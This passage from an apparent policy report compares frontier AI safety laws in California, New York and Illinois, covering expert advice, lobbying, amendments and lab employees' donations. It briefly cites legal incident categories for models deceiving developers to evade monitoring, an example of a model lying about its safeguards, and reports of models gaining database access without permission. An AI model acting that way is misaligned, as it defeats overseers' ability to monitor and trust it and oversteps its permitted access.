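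The group also studied how governments had handled other technologies. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 per cent of computers on the internet within a day, although researchers had warned about weak security for years. Tobacco and oil companies knew from their own research that their products were harmful but told the public otherwise. Pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts made people safer without ruining an industry. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the group chose the cases itself, and some commenters complained that it had neglected cases in which regulation failed.

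The evidence about AI itself was stronger. In a Stanford index, 14 large developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent about their models' effects on society. Much of the evidence of danger came from the companies' own publications. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The following month, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

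Lab employees informed the report, although none of them wrote it. Their test results reached the group through documents that their employers had approved.

### The recommendations

The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that companies know the most about their own models, so the state should make them disclose what they know, and outsiders should check it.

The group wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release and effects after release. It considered outside assessment essential because thousands of independent researchers, with no commercial ties to a company, can find problems that its own staff miss. Many companies' terms of service allowed them to ban or sue people who tested their models without permission, so the group recommended a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who do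 this work in the public interest.

The group also proposed a system for reporting accidents, like those used for aircraft and vaccines. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and the state would start with a short list of harms so that trivial reports did not bury serious ones. The group thought a computing power threshold was useful only as a first filter. It warned against thresholds based on ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build an influential and possibly risky model. It also said any threshold should be easy to change.

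The group did not recommend specific penalties or propose a new rule on who should pay if a model caused a disaster.

### What SB 53 took from the report

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, almost three weeks before the final report. At that point the bill mainly contained whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. The Senate's floor analysis lists the safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports among the Assembly's later changes.

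| Subject | Advice in the final report | In SB 53 before the report? | In the law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Make companies disclose their safety practices | No, but SB 1047 had required a safety protocol | Added: the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | No, but SB 1047 had required them | Added: developers must report within 15 days, and the public may report too |
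| Thresholds | Do not use computing power alone; avoid ordinary measures of company size; allow updates | The figure of 10²⁶ operations came from SB 1047 and Biden's order | Partly followed: a revenue test of $500 million, and yearly advice on updates |
| Third-party assessment | Essential, with a safe harbour for researchers | No, but SB 1047 had required audits | Left out: companies need only describe their use of outside assessors |
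| Penalties | No specific advice | No penalties for the new duties, which did not exist yet | Added: up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protect them, perhaps even when they report lawful conduct | Yes | Kept, but for fewer people |
| CalCompute | No specific advice | Yes | Kept, if the state finds the money |

The statute's wording is good evidence that Wiener's office worked from the report. Its opening findings repeat several of the working group's principles almost word for word. It also requires the Department of Technology, when recommending new thresholds, to consider how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. The working group had listed the same three considerations in the same order, and used the same unusual phrase, "external verifiability".

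The legislature omitted third-party evaluations from one of the principles it copied from the working group. The original had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency". An earlier text of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the amendments of 5 September removed that requirement, according to the Assembly's analysis of the amended text. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to change who the law covers.

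The Assembly's analysis of the 2 September text presents the revenue test as one of the working group's recommendations, although the group had cautioned against ordinary tests of company size. The group did accept that a revenue threshold might suit a law meant to spare startups, and the Assembly's staff gave sparing startups as the reason for the test. Still, legislators seem to have wanted the exemption regardless of the report's advice and used the report to justify it.

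Most of the other ideas came from SB 1047. The report mainly helped Wiener bring them back in a weaker form, with the authority of experts the governor had chosen.

### What the law requires

SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must:

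- publish a framework on ten subjects, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, secure their model weights and manage risks from models that they use only internally;
- follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days;
- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part;
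- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But they too must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, any frontier developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

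The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: injury or death caused by theft of or tampering with model weights, injury or death caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that escaped without hurting anyone would therefore usually count only if it had also deceived its developer in this way.

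*What They Are Saying* (2025), a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the clause on deception as the first of its kind in the world. It gives the example of a model that, during routine testing, lies about how well its safeguards work.

Companies write their own frameworks, so the law penalizes them for breaking a commitment but not for making a weak one. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish if they describe the redactions in general terms. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

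### Why Newsom signed it

The legislature passed both bills comfortably, and their outcomes differed because the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the Senate's final vote on SB 53 as 29 to 8, close to the 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047. The Assembly initially recorded 45 votes to 7 on SB 53, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) later shows 59 in favour.

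SB 53 was also a much easier bill to sign. It dropped SB 1047's duties to take reasonable care and to be able to shut models down, and Wiener's office stressed that it created no new liability for harm caused by AI. In early September, the bill still called for companies to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but the final text does not.

Newsom's staff helped settle the text. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told the committee at its 11 September hearing that he had worked intensively with the administration, and Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's staff and others. In July 2024, Wiener's staff were still hoping for feedback from the administration.

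Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. KQED (2025) reports that it was the first large AI company to do so. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic said that the bill would turn practices it already followed into law, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to disclose less. This was a sensible argument, but it also shows how little Anthropic would have to change under the bill. The company published its compliance plan in December, before any other large AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

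Anthropic's endorsement came three days after the last major amendments, so it cannot have caused them, although the company had given Wiener's office technical advice. It may have reassured Newsom that a leading company could accept the law. The other labs' silence probably mattered at least as much. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all fought SB 1047. At the hearing, the committee's Republican vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms were not taking a position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them.

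The removal of liability, Anthropic's support and the other labs' silence are related explanations. Anthropic had asked for something close to this bill in July 2024, and the other companies had less to oppose once the duty of care was gone.

The trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially changed.

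They also quoted the working group against the bill. Their best example was its warning about company size, which they used to argue that the law should cover small developers of dangerous models too. This would have placed the same burden on their members' smaller competitors. They were less convincing when they claimed that the group had warned against the kind of disclosure about internal use that SB 53 required, because the passage they quoted was about publishing specific vulnerabilities. SB 53 required companies to send confidential summaries to a state office, and the group had written that companies could share sensitive information with the government at little risk if the government kept it secure.

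### Changed minds or political cover

There is little evidence that the report changed Newsom's mind about the danger. He had already said in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that companies must adopt safety protocols. He objected to how SB 1047 tried to achieve this. Li's position may not have changed much either, since she had offered in August 2024 to work with Wiener on a different law.

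The 2025 law looks more like a bargain than an attempt to carry out the experts' advice. The group had called third-party assessment essential and argued for it at length, so it should have had a good chance of surviving if the report had persuaded legislators and the governor on its merits. But the law kept the disclosures that companies were largely making already and dropped the outside checks that some of them might have resisted. It therefore relies heavily on trusting the companies, with little verification.

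The report gave Newsom a reason to sign a bill that revived parts of the one he had vetoed. He could say that he had asked for evidence, received it and acted on it. The group's political balance helped, because a report led by Li was hard to dismiss as the work of SB 1047's supporters. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

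But providing political cover is a form of influence. Wiener added the frameworks and incident reports only after the final report appeared, and it is doubtful that he could have got them past Newsom without it. The report also changed how opponents argued. In 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called a frontier law premature. A year later, CalChamber was asking Wiener to align his bill more closely with the report's findings.

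Newsom might have signed a disclosure bill even without a commission. The models had improved, and companies were publishing more worrying test results. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's restraint. The report probably made it easier for Newsom to sign, but no public record shows what he would have done without it.

### Commissions in other states

State commissions on AI are common, but few resemble California's. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up some kind of AI committee and 18 had published a report. For California, they analysed a 2023 state report on generative AI, not the working group's report.

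The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and education. On government services, the 18 reports together earned 83 per cent of the possible points for benefits and 58 per cent for risks. They described benefits for agriculture but no risks. Fifteen of the states wanted to govern AI responsibly, but eleven also hoped it would help their economies and ten wanted to use it in public services.

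Catastrophic risks hardly came up. The researchers compared the committees' reports with 65 documents from the research literature on AI risk:

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

The researchers acknowledge that some of this gap comes from their method. They picked research documents written to classify risks, whereas a state committee may have been more interested in chatbots for public services. But the gap is far larger for weapons and loss of control than for discrimination, so committees seem to have given these subjects less attention than researchers did.

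California's working group was therefore unusual in treating these risks as its main subject. It also drew on an unusually narrow range of people. Of its 23 contributors, 19 came from two universities about an hour's drive apart, whereas some committees in other states relied on presentations from outside speakers. Some contributors also had their own ideas to promote, and several had already recommended an accident reporting system to the federal government as members of an advisory committee. Such people can write a technically informed report quickly, but other experts might well have put other subjects first.

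The researchers also cite a finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This is weak evidence that committees cause legislation, because a state that already wants to regulate AI has more reason to create a committee.

### Carrying out the law

In November 2026, Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. Cuéllar was one of the co-authors, and the lead writer, Scott Singer, had also been a lead writer of the working group's report. Ziosi and colleagues are well informed about the law's purpose but are not independent judges of whether it was a good idea.

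They regard SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because companies report what they know about risks, and the state uses that information to write better laws. Whether this works will depend on how officials answer questions the statute leaves partly open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones.

The authors also think the law should be strengthened. They write that risks that were hypothetical when it passed have since become "serious, documented concerns", because models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. They want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, prepare for AI systems that automate AI research, and strengthen the outside evaluation of models. The last recommendation is close to the advice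 that the legislature left out of SB 53 a year earlier. By then, OpenAI had also asked the state to strengthen the law.

Several people involved in the study have since changed jobs. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen, another author, joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and Ball, who advised on the study, joined OpenAI. Some of the people who know SB 53 best now work for the companies it regulates or for the office that helps to run it, though this doesn't show that they tailored their advice to a future employer.

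## New York and Illinois compared with California

Most leading AI labs are in or near San Francisco, so California's experience alone can't show whether a state needs frontier model developers nearby to pass a frontier AI law. New York has a large technology industry, but the best-known labs have their headquarters elsewhere. Illinois has no cluster of frontier labs. Both states enacted frontier AI laws after California enacted SB 53, and both laws are stricter than SB 53 in some respects.

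A local AI industry could make a state's AI safety law stricter or weaker. Its employees and researchers can explain the risks to legislators, as they did at the dinners Wiener attended, but it also includes employers that a governor doesn't want to lose. Of the three states, California would likely have the strictest law if the experts have more influence, and the weakest if the employers do.

### Alex Bores and the bill of June 2025

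Assemblymember Alex Bores, who introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, needed less technical help than most legislators. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he has a master's degree in machine learning and spent several years at the data company Palantir. He then worked for startups, including one that used AI models to help banks fight money laundering.

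Bores said he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said they were skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public safety documents. He wanted a minimum standard that would hold even when a company was trying to meet a quarterly profit target. His complaint was about the companies' public behaviour, which people could follow as easily from New York as from San Francisco.

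Bores gave the leading AI companies a first draft of his bill around October 2024, soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a second in December. His bill and SB 1047 both used the phrase "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a $100 million threshold for training costs and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Wiener's sponsors therefore probably influenced New York's bill through their published text, whether or not they spoke to Bores.

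According to Bores, some companies discussed the drafts with him in detail, while others, especially Californian venture capital groups, gave no serious comments and later paid for a campaign to defeat the bill. He had an obvious interest in making his opponents look unreasonable. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that only Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. Investors who shared this view would have had little reason to suggest amendments, because no rewording could have turned Bores's bill into a law of that kind.

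New York's legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* supports the bill by quoting OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats. California's working group cited the same warning that month. The labs' test results had reached both states through a public document, so New York's legislators did not need to know anyone who had run the tests.

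### The case for the bill

The RAISE Act was mainly a transparency bill, but it also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without this rule, a company could publish a careful safety plan, discover a danger during testing and release the model anyway. The bill also required safety plans to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk if they worked.

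Supporters of stricter rules thought SB 53 was too weak on these points. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with California's law by announcing that it did "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks, and could abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. This criticism is fair, although few large companies would want to announce that they did so little. The group praised the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safety measures.

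The word "reasonable" was also the bill's main weakness. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the state's attorney general interpreted the word. Many other laws have the same problem, but courts usually have earlier accidents and common industry practice to guide them, and there was little of either for frontier models in 2025.

The supporters included labour groups, some startups and investors, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had also supported SB 1047. More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill without changes. Transformer also cites a poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported the bill, though, as with the Californian polls, the wording of the question may have affected the result.

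### The campaign against it

Two days before the bill passed, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the leaders of both houses on behalf of the "open source AI community", warning that the bill would damage New York's position as a centre of AI innovation. A release ban is a particular problem for open models because users can remove their safeguards. A developer who knows this has to judge the model's risk without safeguards, and may decide never to release it.

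Startups made a weaker case against the bill, which covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. American Innovators Network, an industry group, warned in *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* that the bill would "crush small startups" with compliance work. The bill would probably have applied to Safe Superintelligence, a startup thought to be doing large-scale training before it had any revenue, but a company that can spend that much on training is not small in any ordinary sense.

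Perault and Ramaswamy raised a constitutional objection to proposals in California and New York, arguing that they imposed costs across the country that far outweighed the local benefits. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not excessively burden trade between states, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Such challenges are hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected one against California's pork rules, even though most of the pork sold there comes from other states.

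Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. State records show that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. The network also tried to reach voters, spending more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act appeared more than six million times.

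In one of the contracts, the lobbying firm J Strategies promised "hyperlocal activation services". The firm would recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and organise petitions and community outreach. Some of the network's Facebook ads also gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Letters from New Yorkers who worked in technology were therefore poor evidence of spontaneous local opposition, although some senders may well have fully agreed with them.

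In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsors say their opponents spent "millions". The network's known spending was much lower. The sponsors may have been counting a super PAC's campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress.

### Universities in the AI Alliance

The AI Alliance began running its own ads on 23 November 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do. It claimed in them that the RAISE Act would "stifle job growth" and slow a technology sector with 400,000 jobs in New York. Field (2025) estimated in the Verge article *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 and might have reached more than two million people.

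Field also pointed out that many of the alliance's members were universities, including New York University and Cornell in New York, and Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth, Northeastern, Notre Dame and Louisiana State elsewhere. The engineering schools at Yale and the University of Pennsylvania also belonged. When Field asked whether they knew they were part of a campaign against the bill, only Northeastern replied, and it did not comment before publication.

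The article's headline says that universities were "part of the push" against the bill. This is true in that they were members of the alliance, but there is no evidence that any of them approved or paid for the ads. The alliance also works on shared datasets and safety research, and a university may join for that reason. University staff may disagree with the alliance's politics, as Stuart Russell of Berkeley did over SB 1047.

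The universities still lent the campaign some authority. In its June letter, the alliance claimed to represent "academic experts" as well as companies, and a legislator could easily have concluded that researchers at Cornell or New York University opposed the bill. The universities could have corrected that impression when a reporter asked them about it, but they did not respond, perhaps only because their press offices were cautious.

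Field lists several financial ties between universities and AI companies. Northeastern, for example, had an agreement that gave 50,000 students and staff access to Anthropic's model Claude, and OpenAI had funded a journalism ethics project at New York University. These ties don't explain the ads very well, because Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law when Hochul signed it. Meta and IBM, which founded the alliance, are more likely to have influenced its position.

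The law also posed little direct risk to the universities, because its final text exempts Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium, and accredited New York colleges doing academic AI research. Universities might still have worried, as Fei-Fei Li did in California, that companies would release fewer open models for their researchers to study.

### Hochul's rewrite

Newsom signed SB 53 while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision. This gave Hochul a ready-made alternative, and she proposed replacing almost all of New York's bill with text based on California's. Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, was furious. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* quotes him as saying that New York could lead on safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" who supported Trump's policy.

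The two sides compromised, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Senate passed the amendments in January 2026 and the Assembly in March. Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

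The table compares the bill of June 2025 with the amended law, whose text is in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Subject | Bill as passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training | Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
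| Safety plan | Must describe reasonable protections that would reduce the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the company handles ten subjects |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger |
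| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Hochul removed the strongest part of the bill, the ban on releasing dangerous models. The new revenue test also excluded companies like Safe Superintelligence from most of the law. They must still publish basic facts about any frontier model they train and report serious incidents. But the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, so a young company could build a very dangerous model and face no fine for hiding an accident.

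Other changes made the law stricter. Large developers must submit summaries of internal risks, as SB 53 also requires. They must also file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay for the new office's work. Privately held companies must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the business. California has no similar company-funded office.

The legislators also kept the 72-hour deadline in the enacted text. Fox News reported that Hochul had extended it to 15 days, California's limit, and Field also wrote that she had lengthened it, but both were probably describing her original proposal. The New York law also requires companies to describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe only their "approach". This small gain might make it harder for companies to publish vague promises.

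Much of the rest of the amended act almost certainly comes from California's SB 53. Both list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, including a novel one about models that deceive their developers, and both have the same rule on falling share prices.

Hochul may have wanted the rewrite partly because the industry lobbied intensely. Her changes gave it much of what it wanted, though its trade groups had asked for a veto. She may also have wanted a law close to SB 53 because it would cost companies little extra, which made it easier to defend against the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of rules. Her stated concern about vagueness explains why she removed the ban on "unreasonable" risk, but not why she cut the penalties by 90 per cent.

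Drafts of the RAISE Act also included outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. The final law has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Losing the whistleblower clause probably mattered less, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report public dangers.

### Illinois adds an audit

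Illinois passed SB 315 on 27 May 2026. The House vote was 110 to 0 and the Senate vote 52 to 5, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). Daniel Didech, a Democrat, sponsored the bill in the House. Governor Pritzker had already indicated that he would sign it, and he did so on 6 July without demanding a rewrite. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

Didech and his colleagues modelled SB 315 in significant part on the Californian and New York laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws nearly identical. The people who settled the wording of SB 53 in Sacramento therefore indirectly wrote much of the Illinois law, perhaps without speaking to a legislator there.

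Illinois's main addition is a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that AI safety experts considered this the country's leading check on the power of the major AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute asked for audits in California in 2024, and both of Wiener's bills included them at some stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with audits by November 2025. Safety groups had therefore been asking for an audit clause for two years before a state enacted one, and that state had no frontier labs.

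TechNet, the trade association that had lobbied on SB 53, opposed the audit. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Springfield Business Journal, which quotes her testimony, also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors check whether a company is following its own published standards. They don't have to decide whether a model is safe, which weakens Linero's objection. If a company has promised to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons, an auditor can ask to see the results. Judging whether the tests were good enough is harder, and she had a point there.

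This narrow task also limits what the audit can achieve, because a company with a weak safety plan could pass easily. California's working group wanted broader checks by researchers with no commercial ties to the companies, whereas in Illinois the company pays its auditor. Still, Illinois followed the working group's advice more closely than California did.

Illinois's other additions are smaller. It requires an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, as California's SB 53 already does, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as going beyond California's. Employees in Illinois can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, which seems to be new.

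Like California, Illinois bars its cities from regulating frontier models. Researchers or campaigners in Chicago who want stricter rules therefore have to persuade the state legislature or Congress.

### Why OpenAI supported the Illinois bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 315, which requires audits. Its plan for federal regulation, published six days after the legislature passed SB 315, may explain the change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent state laws into a national one and then pre-empt the states. The plan mentions SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

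Supporting the Illinois bill fit this plan. If several states had similar laws, OpenAI could present them to Congress as a tested national standard, and a federal law based on them would protect it from stricter state laws later. OpenAI may also have decided that audits were useful, but its support is weak evidence that anyone in Illinois changed its mind.

OpenAI's position probably made the vote in Illinois easier. California legislators voted for SB 1047 in August 2024 despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In Illinois, two of the leading labs supported audits, and the remaining opposition was about one clause.

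### The three states side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local AI workforce | Most of the leading labs | Large technology industry, but the best-known labs have their headquarters elsewhere | No cluster of frontier labs |
| Outside help with the text | Sponsors such as Encode, the governor's expert report, technical advice from Anthropic | AI companies' comments on two drafts; later, the text of SB 53 | The texts of the two earlier laws |
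| Organised opposition | Trade associations | Trade associations, the AI Alliance and a group that Andreessen Horowitz backs | TechNet, mainly against the audit |
| Governor | Commissioned the report and negotiated the text | Demanded a rewrite | Signed without a rewrite |
| Final law | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days | Similar, with reports within 72 hours and a new state office | Similar, with a yearly outside audit |

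*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats the three laws as versions of one approach built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. John Bailey, who wrote it, considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. Free-market groups had opposed SB 1047, so his support suggests that the milder approach won over some people who would have opposed a stricter one.

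The table can't show whether nearby labs weaken a law, because the three states rank in the same order by the size of their AI workforce and by the date of their law. California has the most labs and the weakest law, and it acted first. Illinois, which acted last, has the fewest labs and the only compulsory audit. Timing could also explain these differences, since each later state had an earlier law to build on, less resistance from the leading companies and more evidence of what the models could do.

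New York's legislature offers a slightly better test because it voted in June 2025, before either of the other laws was final. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Wiener proposed SB 53's new transparency requirements the next month. New York's legislators were therefore willing to pass a release ban when SB 53 did not yet require safety plans, so their distance from the labs did not make them cautious. But California's legislature had passed an even more demanding bill in 2024, and Wiener had scaled back his ambitions because the governor vetoed it.

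The governors differed more than the legislatures did. All three legislatures passed strong bills, by comfortable margins where the votes are known. Newsom vetoed California's first bill, SB 1047, Hochul rewrote New York's, and Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315. This fits the idea that governors protect local employers, since Pritzker had the least to lose if AI companies moved away. It also fits a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic supported Pritzker's bill. SB 315 lacked SB 1047's duty of care and shutdown requirement, so he might have been less willing to sign SB 1047.

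The Illinois law shows that a state can pass a strict safety law without frontier labs nearby. But Illinois might not have acted if nobody in San Francisco had written SB 1047 first. Local experts may matter most for the first law on a new subject, and much less once other states have a text to copy.

The states have also begun to work together more openly. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* that AI policy leaders from all three states jointly called for companies to negotiate the pace of development with policymakers and accept independent verification. If the states' next laws resemble one another, the similarity will be even weaker evidence about local influence.

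States that considered a frontier bill but did not pass one would make a better comparison. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, neither of which is among the three states whose laws Bailey compares. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's bill in 2025. Like Illinois, Michigan has no cluster of frontier labs, so learning why its bill stalled could help show whether Illinois is an exception. Massachusetts would also be useful because it has many AI researchers but none of the leading labs' headquarters.

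## Donations by lab employees and campaign spending

Federal candidates and super PACs have to report who donated to them and where each donor works. Lab employees gave most heavily to groups and candidates that favour AI regulation, above all to Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, two state legislators who had written frontier AI laws before running for Congress. Both races mattered to the states because Congress could override state AI laws.

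### What OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave

Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* for the San Francisco newsroom Mission Local, analysed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. They compared the total given by each lab's employees with donations by the labs' leaders.

| Recipient | Anthropic employees | OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
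| Wiener's campaign | About $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
| Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules | $2.2 million from five people | None reported |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC for Bores | $790,000 from one person | $200,000 from one person |
| Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for AI regulation | None reported | $205,000 from two people |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the same side as his staff, giving $1 million to Public First. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network on the opposing side that spent heavily against Bores, and to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave only $7,000, to a Democratic senator who had introduced an AI safety bill.

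Pho and Waldron concluded that OpenAI's employees had donated like Anthropic's and not like OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, supports this. In June it listed $12.6 million in donations from OpenAI employees, but $12.5 million of that was a single gift from Brockman to Leading the Future. Almost all the rest went to Wiener and Bores, so taking the total as a measure of staff opinion would get that opinion backwards.

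The conclusion is sound for the people who donated, but few did. Six people gave about 87 per cent of the Anthropic money in the table. The OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and apparently another $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, together about two thirds of the OpenAI money in the table.

Gifts to the candidates' own campaigns are a better guide to how many employees cared, because federal law limits each donor to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election. The average gift to Bores was about $5,600 at Anthropic and $5,400 at OpenAI. The companies differed much more in the share of staff who gave, which was about 0.8 per cent at Anthropic and 0.15 per cent at OpenAI, based on LinkedIn staff counts from July 2026. Far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month.

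The donors were also unrepresentative of the staff. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work on AI safety. It suggests that some of the giving reflects effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to donate where they expect to do the most good. Members of LessWrong, an online forum popular with Bay Area safety researchers, had publicly urged one another to support Bores and Wiener. Donations from 45 people who read the same forum and know one another should not be counted as independent judgments.

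Google DeepMind's employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, according to Pho and Waldron, but $250,000 of that came from one engineer's donation to Public First. Four people at DeepMind donated to Wiener, including Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had resigned over the company's work for the Pentagon. Turner told the reporters he was worried partly because no law required labs to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government.

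### What the filings leave out

Campaigns don't have to name a donor until that person's gifts reach $200, so their filings leave out many small gifts. These are probably more common among junior staff than among people with millions of dollars in shares.

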